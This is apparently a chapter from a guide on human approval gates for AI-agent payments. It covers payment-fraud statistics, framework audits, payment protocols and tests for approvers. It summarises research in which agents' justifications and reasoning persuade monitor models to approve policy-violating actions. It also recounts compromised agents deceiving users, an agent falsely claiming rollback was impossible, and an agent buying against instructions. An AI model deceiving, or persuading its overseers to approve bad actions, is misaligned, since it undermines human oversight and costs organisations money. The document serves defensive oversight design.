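### Payments that customers approve under a false story

Banks have the same problem on a much larger scale. In an authorized payment scam, a criminal persuades the customer to send the money. The customer logs in properly, sees the right amount and account number, and approves the payment. UK Finance counted 248,070 such cases in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million, 19 percent more than in 2024. Losses from unauthorized payments fell 5 percent to £703.4 million.

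Some of these victims meant to pay a real person or company, but a criminal redirected the money to another account. Others paid the recipient they intended, but for something that didn't exist, such as a fake investment. Between 2020 and 2025, losses from redirected payments fell from about £220 million to £139 million, while losses from payments made for a false reason rose from about £200 million to £437 million. Some of the rise comes from older scams, because UK Finance records a loss when someone confirms the fraud, which can take years with a fake investment.

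The fraudulent supplier payment is a case of redirection. UK Finance calls this an invoice and mandate scam and recorded 2,305 cases in 2025, with losses of £41.3 million. Business accounts lost 68 percent of that money, averaging about £23,000 per business case. These scams are hard to spot partly because businesses regularly make large payments, so a fraudulent one doesn't stand out.

Businesses also recovered less of what they lost to these scams, 38 percent compared with 71 percent for individuals. British banks must reimburse many scam victims, but the rule covers only individuals, charities and very small businesses, up to £85,000. A manufacturer that loses $248,000 probably can't rely on it.

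The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts total payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) at €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17 percent from 2023. Credit transfers, in which the payer sends money directly from a bank account, made up €2.5 billion of this.

Tricking the payer accounted for 74 percent of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65 percent in 2023. In most other cases, criminals issued the payment themselves. Only 1 or 2 percent of the fraud involved altering a genuine payment order, the attack dynamic linking is meant to stop. The figures start in 2022, after the dynamic linking rule took effect, so they can't show whether the rule reduced such attacks or whether criminals just find it easier to trick people.

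Strong authentication, which checks two independent factors such as a phone and a fingerprint, appears to reduce card fraud. For card payments within the EEA in 2024, the fraud rate was twice as high without it as with it. For credit transfers, the fraud rate was higher with strong authentication, which the EBA and ECB attribute to banks' tendency to apply it to larger or riskier transfers and exempt safer ones, such as those between a customer's own accounts. But strong authentication can do little to prevent the three-quarters of the fraud in which the real customer approves the payment. When announcing the report, the EBA (2025) said that the manipulation of payers would require new measures.

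One exemption is relevant to standing permissions for agents. A customer who uses strong authentication once to add someone to a list of trusted payees can then pay them without it. These payments had a higher fraud rate than credit transfers overall, though the rate was still very low. The report doesn't give the cause, but it may be that a payee added under a false story stays on the list. A company faces the same risk if it adds a false account to its supplier file.

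### Name checks, warnings and delays

Before a transfer, many banks compare the name the payer entered with the name on the recipient's account and warn the payer if they differ. UK Finance says these checks and other warnings may help catch redirected payments. It is less hopeful about fake investments, because a victim who trusts the recipient is likely to ignore a warning.

The diverging trends since 2020 fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence for it. UK Finance doesn't compare similar payments with and without a name check, and criminals may have moved to fake investments for other reasons. Invoice scam cases involving individuals also fell by 63 percent between 2020 and 2025, while those involving businesses fell by only 33 percent.

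A name check on the supplier payment takes seconds, and the gate should block the payment if the names don't match. A match is much less informative, because a criminal may have opened an account under a similar company name. A match also doesn't show that the supplier asked for the money to go to that account, so the purchasing officer still has to call the supplier.

The evidence on broader policies is a little better. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent evaluation, published in July by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, which found that the regulator's scam policies reduced losses in their first year. These policies included requiring banks to reimburse victims, with the cost shared between the sending and receiving banks, and publishing figures on each bank's performance. The result therefore doesn't show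 how much any single warning or delay contributed.

This finding seems to conflict with the 19 percent increase that UK Finance reported. This may be partly because UK Finance also counts payments outside the reimbursement rule, such as international transfers and payments by larger companies.

British banks have been able to hold suspicious payments for longer since October 2024, but UK Finance doesn't give a separate figure for the losses this prevented. Another scheme, the Banking Protocol, trains branch staff to recognize possible scam victims and call the police. In 2025, staff made 12,034 emergency calls, and UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million in losses, or about £4,900 per call.

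In one case from April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 came back to their branch because the company wanted another £15,000. A staff member called the police, who arrested two men waiting outside in a van. The staff member could judge the request without having heard the roofers' pushy sales pitch. An approver who hasn't yet read the agent's explanation has a similar advantage.

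### How often people notice a deceptive agent

People may react differently to an agent they have chosen to use than bank customers do to human criminals. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested this with 303 participants and nine scenarios, including hiring, healthcare, software development, travel and email. Each participant worked through three scenarios with an agent that attackers had compromised. The researchers then asked whether anything about the agent's output had seemed unusual.

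Participants received one of three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 2.7 percent correctly identified the deception. Participants understood that some tasks were risky, but this didn't make them more observant. They rated the medical task as the most serious, yet only 7.3 percent noticed anything wrong with it.

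The interrupting alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. Compared with the disclaimer, it raised detection from 6.3 to 40 percent when the agent wrote a cover letter and from 9.8 to 50 percent when it searched the web. Detection rose only from 7.9 to 15 percent in the travel task and from 9.3 to 15 percent in the email task. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and make checking easy. A participant could reread a letter quickly, whereas checking an itinerary or verifying that an email was genuine took more effort. This difference in effort could plausibly explain the results, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

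The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper gives the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. One table lists 85 of the 303 participants (28 percent) as having noticed an attack, possibly because each person had three chances to notice one. By any of these counts, most participants did not notice an attack.

The alert also worked only because the software detected suspicious output from the agent. A gate usually can't distinguish a well-forged letter from a genuine one. But it can flag simple facts, such as a new account number, and give the approver a quick way to check them. A warning such as "This account is new. Call the supplier on the number below" is more useful than "AI can make mistakes".

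Warnings can also make people too confident. Some participants who missed the deception said they felt safer because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-protected system. An approval card should therefore name each fact that someone has checked and the source they used, and avoid general assurances such as "security checks complete".

### What a persuasive explanation can do

An agent's explanation can persuade an approver as well as distract them from the card. In *Access to agent CoT makes monitors vulnerable to persuasion*, Za, Bainiaskina and colleagues tested whether one language model could persuade another, the monitor, to approve a bad action. They wrote 40 tasks in software engineering, customer support, finance and social media. In each one, the agent had to justify an action that broke the monitor's policy.

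*Persuade Me If You Can*, the 2025 paper on the same experiment, reports that the monitor approved 7 percent of actions when it saw only the actions themselves. It approved 43 percent when it also read a justification from the most capable agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 54 percent when it could read the agent's step-by-step reasoning too. Access to the reasoning seems to have given the agent another way to persuade the monitor, rather than exposing the manipulation.

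The experiment used models that are now old and were not trained to reason at length. The researchers wrote the bad actions themselves, so the agents only had to defend them. Every action broke the policy, so a monitor that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The results show how much harm a justification can do, but not how often it would help a monitor approve a good action.

*Persuasion Attacks Can Decrease Effectiveness of CoT Monitoring* describes a similar experiment and tests a possible remedy, which is to have a second model check the facts in the agent's argument. Approvals of bad actions fell by up to 45 percent when this fact-checker came from a different model family than the monitor, but by only 6 percent when the same model did both jobs. Two copies of one model probably miss many of the same errors. A company that uses models to check claims should therefore get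 the monitor and the fact-checker from different developers.

AI can also persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human persuaders who had cash incentives and time to prepare. They included the most persuasive ordinary participants, selected through a four-round tournament, and elite debaters, some of whom were coached. The AI still changed people's opinions more than the human persuaders did.

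An agent can be persuasive without stating anything false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarizes earlier large experiments in which the amount of factual detail mattered more than tailoring the message to the reader. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot changed people's views even though 95.7 percent of its claims passed the researchers' accuracy threshold.

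An approval step that only checks an agent's claims one by one can miss facts the agent left out. For example, the agent could correctly write that an invoice is overdue and that the factory needs the parts, but omit that the company is disputing the invoice because half the last delivery was defective. Every claim would pass, but the payment would still be a mistake. The company therefore needs its own list of questions for each type of action.

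Most of these studies with people measured opinions on public issues, which may be easier to change than a finance manager's decision about her employer's money. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. A gate could display "The agent wrote this to get your approval" above the explanation. The label would be easy to add, but the experiment did not involve approvals, so relying on the label would be risky. A safer rule is for approvers to make a first decision before discussing a payment with the agent.

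### Checking the claims behind the supplier payment

The company can treat the agent's justification as a set of claims to check. The procedure has five steps:

1. The gate lists the facts that the action depends on. Most come from a fixed list for that type of action, and the agent's justification may add others.
2. For each claim, the company decides whether it would still allow the action if the claim were false. If it wouldn't, the claim is decisive.
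3. The gate or a person looks for evidence in a source that the agent can neither write to nor choose.
4. The approver makes a first decision from the action record and this evidence, before reading anything the agent wrote.
5. If the evidence contradicts a decisive claim, or nobody can find any evidence for it, the gate refuses the action.

The company can decide in advance which claims on the fixed list are decisive. A language model can help find extra claims in the agent's text, but it should only be able to add to the list. Otherwise, an attacker who misled the model could get it to remove a decisive claim.

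For the fraudulent $248,000 payment, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Decisive? | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company ordered and received the goods | Yes | Purchase order and warehouse receipt | Confirmed |
| The invoice is unpaid | Yes | Bank records of past payments | Confirmed |
| The company has no dispute with the supplier | Yes | The purchasing department | Confirmed |
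| The supplier now uses account 4407118293 | Yes | Call to the supplier on the number already on file | Contradicted |
| Production will stop tomorrow | No | The production manager | Contradicted: parts will last three weeks |

The first three claims are true, which is typical of a good invoice scam. The criminal uses a real debt and changes only where the money goes. An approver who checked a few facts at random could easily be reassured.

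The company should also review the sources it uses to check the reason, as it does its communication channels, and rule out any that the agent can edit. An agent that handles invoices can probably enter them in the accounting system. If it can, an invoice in that system shows only that the agent entered it, possibly because someone deceived the agent. The warehouse receipt is better evidence because a different person created it when the goods arrived.

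The company would pay a genuine invoice whether or not the factory was short of parts, so the claim about production affects only when the company pays. The claim is still worth a quick call to the production manager, because if the agent has given a false reason for hurrying, the company should check the rest of the request more carefully and find out where the claim came from.

The purchasing officer calls the supplier to check the account number. The clerk there reads out 2205664170, which doesn't match the action record, so the gate blocks the payment and alerts the company's security staff.

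The gate also refuses if nobody at the supplier answers before the deadline. This refusal means only that the company couldn't check the claim in time, so the agent can ask again later and the purchasing officer can try the supplier the next day. The log should record contradicted claims separately from unchecked ones, because only a contradiction points to an error or an attack.

The finance manager's card, which may reach her before that call, would show the evidence in a few lines:

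```
Goods received:    CONFIRMED, warehouse receipt, 24 November
Invoice unpaid:    CONFIRMED, bank records, 7 December
Dispute:           NONE, purchasing department, 7 December
Supplier account:  NOT CONFIRMED, purchasing officer to call
Deadline:          CONTRADICTED, production manager, 7 December
```

Each completed check has a source and a date, so she can ask someone if a result looks odd. The card doesn't count the confirmed claims or show an overall score, because a score of 80 percent might wrongly suggest that four good results make up for a wrong account number.

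The same procedure works for other actions. In the Replit case, an engineer could have tested the agent's claim that rollback was impossible by restoring a backup to a separate machine. This test would not have relied on the agent and would have shown that the claim was false.

### What the approver loses without the explanation

If the agent's explanation is withheld, the approver may refuse a legitimate payment. The agent may know something that isn't in the company's files, for example that the supplier has merged with another firm and now uses that firm's bank account. Without the explanation, the manager sees only a new account and an unfamiliar name.

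The language models described earlier made much the same decisions without the explanation, but they also had the user's original request, which showed what the action was for. A manager who receives an unexpected payment request has less information to judge it by.

Much of what the agent knows can still reach the manager as a claim. If the agent reports a merger, the gate can add it to the list, and someone can look it up in a public company register. The manager then gets the fact and the evidence for it, without the agent's argument about what she should conclude.

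She can also read the full explanation after her first decision. What happens next should depend on which way it changes her mind:

- If she approved at first and now has doubts, she can refuse immediately.
- If she refused at first and now wants to approve, the gate adds the new reason to the list of claims. She can approve only after someone has checked it.

Under this rule, an approver can refuse a payment because of the agent's explanation but needs evidence to approve one. The studies above did not test this rule on human approvers, so its benefit is uncertain. Approvers may also stubbornly stick to a first decision, which would cause some wrong refusals. For a $3,000 payment to a known supplier, showing the explanation from the start and accepting a small risk may be more sensible.

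Suppose that one in 200 requests to pay a new account is fraudulent, and that the company wrongly refuses 10 percent of the honest ones because it can't confirm them in time. Among 200 requests, the rule stops one fraud and delays about 20 honest payments. If each request is for $248,000 and the company could never recover stolen money, the rule saves money as long as the average delay costs less than about $12,400. A late fee is usually much smaller than that, but a halted production line could cost more.

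When a delay would be expensive, the company can offer to pay the account already on file. This is a different action, so it needs a new record and new approvals. But because the company has used the account before, the payment needs only two approvers and no waiting period. If the letter was forged, the supplier still gets its money. If the supplier has closed the old account, the bank will normally return the $248,000, and the company will have lost only some time.

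Some reasons are impossible to check because they are predictions or judgments. The agent may write that the supplier will end the relationship if the company pays late, and no database can confirm that. The manager can ask people who know the supplier, but she still has to decide how seriously to take the warning. If that judgment affects her decision, she should record it in her own words so an auditor can tell which parts of the decision rested on evidence and which on her opinion.

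## Testing an approval system before relying on it

Before the manufacturer uses its gate to release real money, someone should try to make the gate fail. Testing the software is easier than testing the approvers, because a program usually does the same thing when given the same input. Measuring how well people catch bad requests takes many more trials and always leaves some uncertainty.

### A checklist for the software

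Kodathala and colleagues divide their two-part test into seven properties. For the supplier payment, an auditor could check them like this:

| Property | Test | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't answer for the approver | With all the access the agent has, try to read, create or send an approval, and to register or recover an approver's key | The gate accepts an approval that the approver didn't give |
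| One action only | Approve a payment, then change each detail in turn before it runs | The gate pays anything other than what the approver signed |
| Single use | Submit one approval twice: in quick succession, at the same moment, after a restart and after restoring a backup | The bank receives more than one payment |
| Faithful display | Change one detail of the action record at a time and compare the cards | Two different payments produce the same card, or the agent's text appears as the gate's own |
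| Verifiable record | Give an outsider the stored approval and the approver's public key, but no access to company systems | The outsider can't tell who approved what, or accepts an altered copy |
| Limited scope | Use a standing permission just outside each of its limits, and again after it expires | Any of these payments runs without a new approval |
| Limited volume | Send many requests in one session, then spread them over several sessions and agents | The approver gets more requests than the limit allows, or the total paid exceeds the cap |

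The auditor should run these tests on a copy of the system connected to a simulated bank, and read the results from the bank's ledger. Kodathala and colleagues did the same in their experiments and ignored what the agent reported.

The first test should be an honest payment, because a gate that refused everything would pass nearly every test in the table. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) run a similar check on their mathematical models in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*. Before they accept a proof that a stricter protocol prevents a bad outcome, they check that an ordinary purchase can still go through.

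The auditor also has to test every route into the system. Jiang and colleagues found that the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which shopping agents use at checkout, has one interface that requires an identifier to prevent repeated orders and another that makes it optional. An auditor who tested only the stricter interface would pass the system and miss the weakness in the other.

These tests can't reveal payments that never reached the gate. To find them, the auditor can compare the bank's list of outgoing payments with the gate's list of used approvals. Schrock (2026) likewise argues in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* that if a policy requires a signed approval record and none exists, someone has bypassed the control.

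### Results for ten agent frameworks

In their October 2026 audit of ten agent runtimes, or frameworks, Kodathala and colleagues examined the properties beyond the display. They replaced the language model with a simple stand-in so that the model's behavior couldn't affect the results.

The test of whether an approval covers only one action depended on who could change the action afterwards. Edits by the approver were acceptable because the system is meant to allow them. A framework failed if anyone who could resume the paused run could also change the action. It partly passed if it prevented this but still allowed changes by someone with access to the database of saved runs.

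| Framework | Version | One action only | Single use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.23.1 | Pass | Partial |
| AutoGen (code approval) | 0.7.5 | Pass | Pass |
| Model Context Protocol Python SDK | 2.3.0 | Pass | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | 2.12.0 | Partial | Partial |
| LangGraph | 1.2.15 | Fail | Partial |
| Agno | 3.1.3 | Fail | Partial |
| Pydantic AI | 2.56.0 | Fail | Partial |
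| CrewAI (check before a tool call) | 1.15.27 | Fail, low severity | Pass |

The table leaves out two of the ten because the library smolagents 1.26.0 has no built-in approval step and Kodathala and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw 2026.10.3 only by reading its code. A "partial" result for single use means an approval worked again after someone restored an earlier state of the run.

The OpenAI library passed because it ties each approval to one exact set of details and rejects a resumed run if those details have changed. The four that failed did not keep the approved details fixed until the action ran.

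None of the seven frameworks where volume could be measured limited the number of requests within a run. In five, the agent could create 20 pending approvals in a single turn. None of the frameworks appeared to produce a signed record that an outsider could verify, though this finding comes from reading their interfaces, not from an experiment.

Kodathala and colleagues left the first property out of their counts. The approval code in these frameworks normally runs in the same process as the agent, so they treated that code as within the agent's reach by design.

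The results describe what a developer gets by default. A careful team can display the exact details, give each approval a nonce and an expiry, and allow only a trusted service to resume a run. These measures close several of the gaps, so an auditor has to test what a company has built with LangGraph. The researchers also wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor but didn't run them, so the audit can't be used to rank those products.

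Results can also change from one version to the next. An earlier report found that Agno let people change approved actions in versions up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues found the same fault in 3.0.10 and 3.1.3. Version 3.1.3 blocked simple reuse of an approval but still allowed reuse after someone restored an earlier state. A company should therefore keep its tests and rerun them after every update.

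### Four designs judged by the same properties

Developers can also build on a published protocol. The table compares four designs, mostly by the requirements in their documents. The entries for Model Context Protocol (MCP) prompts draw on the tests by Kodathala and colleagues.

| Property | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | MCP form prompts | CHEQ draft | EP receipts draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can't answer for the approver | Yes, when the user approves each purchase | Depends on the client program | Yes, if the user reaches the right server | Yes, if the approver holds the key |
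| One action only | Yes, if the software makes every check | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single use | Version 0.2 added protection against reuse | Not applicable | A goal, without details | Yes |
| Faithful display | Required, but the sample card falls short | No | Text comes from the service, not the agent | Required |
| Verifiable record | Yes | No | Planned, with the signature format unfinished | Yes |
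| Limited scope | User signs limits in advance | No standing permissions | One confirmation per action | One approval per action |
| Limited volume | Only if the developer stores running totals | Recommended for client programs | Not covered | Left to company policy |

#### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google designed AP2 for agents that shop and pay. The user consents through mandates, digitally signed statements of what the agent may buy and pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. In direct mode, the user reviews and approves the finished purchase on a "trusted surface", a display that no language model may operate. In autonomous mode, the user signs a set of limits and leaves, and the agent later signs a purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment provider must use ordinary, predictable code to check that the purchase fits the limits.

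Both mandates contain a digest of the checkout that the merchant signed, so neither should work for a different purchase. In practice, this protection depends on how developers use the software. Jiang and colleagues report ten new problems in AP2, including that Google's software checks that a payment belongs to the final checkout only if the calling program supplies the expected value.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the software doesn't always identify a payee by a unique identifier. This seems to contradict Kodathala and colleagues, who couldn't redirect a payment because the software compared the merchants' identifiers. The test data probably explains the difference, since the weakness appears only when an identifier is missing. An auditor should therefore repeat the tests with incomplete records. Jiang and colleagues note that they studied specifications and sample code, and that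 other parts of a real payment system might catch these errors.

Repeated use needs particular care in autonomous mode. Kodathala and colleagues found that two payments, each within budget, could together exceed it unless the developer stored the running total. Under AP2, agents must not present another set of signed limits unless they have received a rejection for the previous one. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so an auditor should check that the merchant or payment provider enforces this rule.

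Even a perfect implementation would not ensure that what the user signed matches what the user wanted. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high risk in at least one of the five deployment types they studied. They found no complete public deployment, so they built their own for testing, and their ratings assume that a company has added no defenses.

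In one demonstration, a user wants a single camera for no more than $50. The agent prepares a mandate that allows up to $80 and doesn't restrict who gets the money. The trusted surface shows these terms in full, and the user accepts them, assuming the higher limit leaves room for extra costs at checkout. The merchant then charges $80, and all the signatures are valid.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface compare the mandate with the user's request and refuse to sign if the mandate's limit is higher. An auditor can test this by requesting a $50 limit and preparing a mandate with an $80 limit. The comparison works only if the system stores the original request where the agent can't rewrite it.

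The same gap can make disputes hard to settle. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, yet nothing in them links the charge to the instruction. Luitel suggests giving each task a reference that appears in every company's records, along with signed limits that the retailer checks before the sale. AP2 supplies some of this evidence but doesn't settle who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its records. An auditor could make a test purchase, collect the records and ask an outsider to reconstruct what the user had authorized.

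#### Model Context Protocol prompts

The MCP library passed the framework audit's test for changed actions because the action's details stay on the server, where the agent can't alter them. But the user's answer to a server's form doesn't name an action, and the form can look the same for different payments. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the user knew what the action was, only that it stayed the same after the user accepted it.

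According to Kodathala and colleagues, the specification already directs sensitive requests to another mode, which sends the user to a separate web page. A payment gate can open its own approval page through that mode and reserve forms for harmless questions, such as the user's preferred date format.

#### CHEQ

Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025), in *CHEQ*, propose moving confirmation to a separate server. If an agent tries to book a flight, it would work like this:

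1. The airline holds the booking and returns a set of links.
2. The agent passes the links to the user's app, which opens the confirmation server. The user logs in there.
3. The confirmation server gets the booking details directly from the airline, which has signed them, and shows them to the user.
4. If the user accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and returns the details to the airline.
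5. The agent asks the airline for the result.

The agent writes none of the text on the confirmation page, but it does carry the links, so the user's app should open only links to a confirmation server the user has already chosen. Rosenberg and colleagues were mainly concerned with agents that make mistakes, and a hostile agent is a harder test.

The final signature comes from the confirmation server, not the user's device, so an outsider has to trust whoever runs the server. The July 2025 draft, which was due to expire in January 2026, also left the details of the signature undecided. It requires protection against reuse, but its sample record has neither a nonce nor an expiry time.

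CHEQ can also keep private details from the agent. The agent can ask a bank to start a transfer, and the user then enters the account numbers on the bank's own page. For the supplier payment, the agent would never supply an account number.

#### Authorization receipts

The EP receipt, mentioned earlier as a way to prove an approval to outsiders, comes closest in theory to meeting the seven properties. The approver's signature covers the action, the policy that applied, and a nonce of at least 128 bits. A refusal is also signed and permanently closes the request.

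A valid receipt doesn't show that the approver's key is still valid. If the company had cancelled the key an hour after the payment, an outsider's check of the receipt would still succeed. That is acceptable for an auditor reviewing a past payment, but a gate should check the current list of keys before it releases money.

Schrock also requires the company, not the firm running the approval service, to control that list. Otherwise, that firm could register its own key under the finance manager's name and produce approvals that look genuine.

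The draft describes three levels of enforcement. At the strongest level, the system that performs the action, such as the bank's, verifies the approval before acting. At the middle level, a gate stands between the agent and the account password. At the weakest level, the system only keeps records and doesn't block any actions. The manufacturer's gate is at the middle level unless the bank agrees to check approvals, and whoever controls the gate's code can still bypass it.

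As of July 2026, the sample software didn't yet implement several of these rules. It didn't label receipts with their enforcement level or give less credit to a list of keys that only the operator had signed. A buyer can't assume that a product has these protections just because the draft requires them.

### Testing the approvers

None of these designs guarantees that the finance manager will read the card. An organization can test whether approvers read the cards by planting false requests among the real ones and counting how many the approvers accept.

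A planted request should contain an error that the approver has a fair chance of finding. An amount on the card that differs from the invoice tests whether the purchasing officer reads the card. She can't detect a forged letter about a new account from the card alone. To test whether she would catch one, the auditor can invent a supplier whose phone number reaches the audit team, then see whether she calls the number and acts on the answer.

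The gate must never release a planted payment, whatever the approvers decide. It can keep a list of planted requests that neither the agent nor the approvers can see, and mark any approval of a planted request as used as soon as the approval arrives. The payment's destination should also be an account the company owns, in case this protection fails.

#### How many trials a test needs

Suppose an approver refuses all of 60 planted requests. If her true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5 percent when p is 4.9 percent. A perfect score is therefore consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With one miss in 60, that upper limit rises to nearly 8 percent.

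If a test produces no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is approximately three divided by the number of trials. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 percent therefore takes about 300 trials without a miss.

Few companies could run that many tests on one person. An approver who gets one planted request a month would need five years to reach 60. Ten approvers would reach 60 together in six months and 300 in two and a half years. But a weak approver can go unnoticed in the combined figure. If one of the ten misses a fifth of bad requests and the others miss none, she has about a one in four chance of catching all six of hers in the first six months, which would give the group a perfect score.

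The mix of errors also matters. If the 60 requests include ten examples each of six kinds of error, a perfect score is still consistent with a miss rate as high as about 26 percent for any one kind. A company with limited time should concentrate on the errors that would cost it the most, such as a changed account number.

For payments that need two approvers, testers should send both the same planted request. The main figure to measure is how often both accept it, since the approvers' mistakes may not be independent.

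#### What a refusal means

The company also needs to know how often approvers refuse honest requests. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is bad, and that a reviewer catches 98 percent of the bad ones and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the rest. Language models came close to these rates with a trusted card, once the researchers set aside the refusals caused by placeholder text. Out of 100,000 requests, the results would be:

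| | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad requests | 98 | 2 |
| 99,900 honest requests | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only 98 of the 2,096 refusals are correct, or about one in 21. If the reviewer wrongly refused 16 percent of honest requests, as the models did before that adjustment, about one in 164 refusals would be correct.

The reviewer is still useful, because only two bad requests get through instead of 100. But the company should treat a refusal as a reason to check the payment, not as proof of fraud, and it needs enough staff to do the checking. If nobody follows up, or if colleagues complain about every delayed payment, approvers may learn that refusing causes trouble and start to accept more requests.

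#### How planted requests change behavior

Adding false requests changes the work that the test is supposed to measure. If the company adds ten to every 1,000 real requests, about 11 in 1,010 are now bad, and the same reviewer would be right in about one refusal in three. Finding bad requests more often may keep approvers alert. But the measured catch rate may then overstate how many they would catch without planted requests, so the company should either keep planting them or expect attention to decline.

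Approvers may also learn to recognize the tests. Planted requests that always arrive on a Monday, or always involve an unfamiliar supplier, would measure how well people spot tests. Testers can check for this by comparing how long approvers take over similar-looking planted and real requests. If approvers consistently take longer over the planted ones, they may be recognizing them as tests.

More seriously, an approver may assume a real attack is only a test and refuse it without telling anyone. The reporting procedure should therefore be the same for tests and real attacks, and security staff should respond to every report until the audit team confirms that it planted the request.

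Schrock recommends drills that approvers have consented to. The company can tell them that planted requests will appear over the coming year without giving dates. Schrock also suggests tracking how quickly people sign and how often they refuse. An answer within two seconds of a long card appearing is good evidence that nobody read it. If approvers never refuse anything, the filters that screen requests beforehand may be excellent, or approval may have become a formality. Planted requests help distinguish between these explanations.

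The people who run the tests should not build the gate, operate the agent or supervise the approvers. Builders might choose errors that their own card makes easy to spot, and a supervisor could use the results to settle an unrelated dispute. Internal audit is a natural choice in a large company, and a smaller one could hire an outside firm. No agent that asks for approvals should take part in the tests or see the results, because it would learn what the approvers miss.

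The company should tell each approver soon after a test what she missed. Punishing approvers for single misses would encourage them to refuse anything unusual, which would delay payments. If several approvers miss the same error, the card is more likely at fault than they are, and the company should change it before retraining them.
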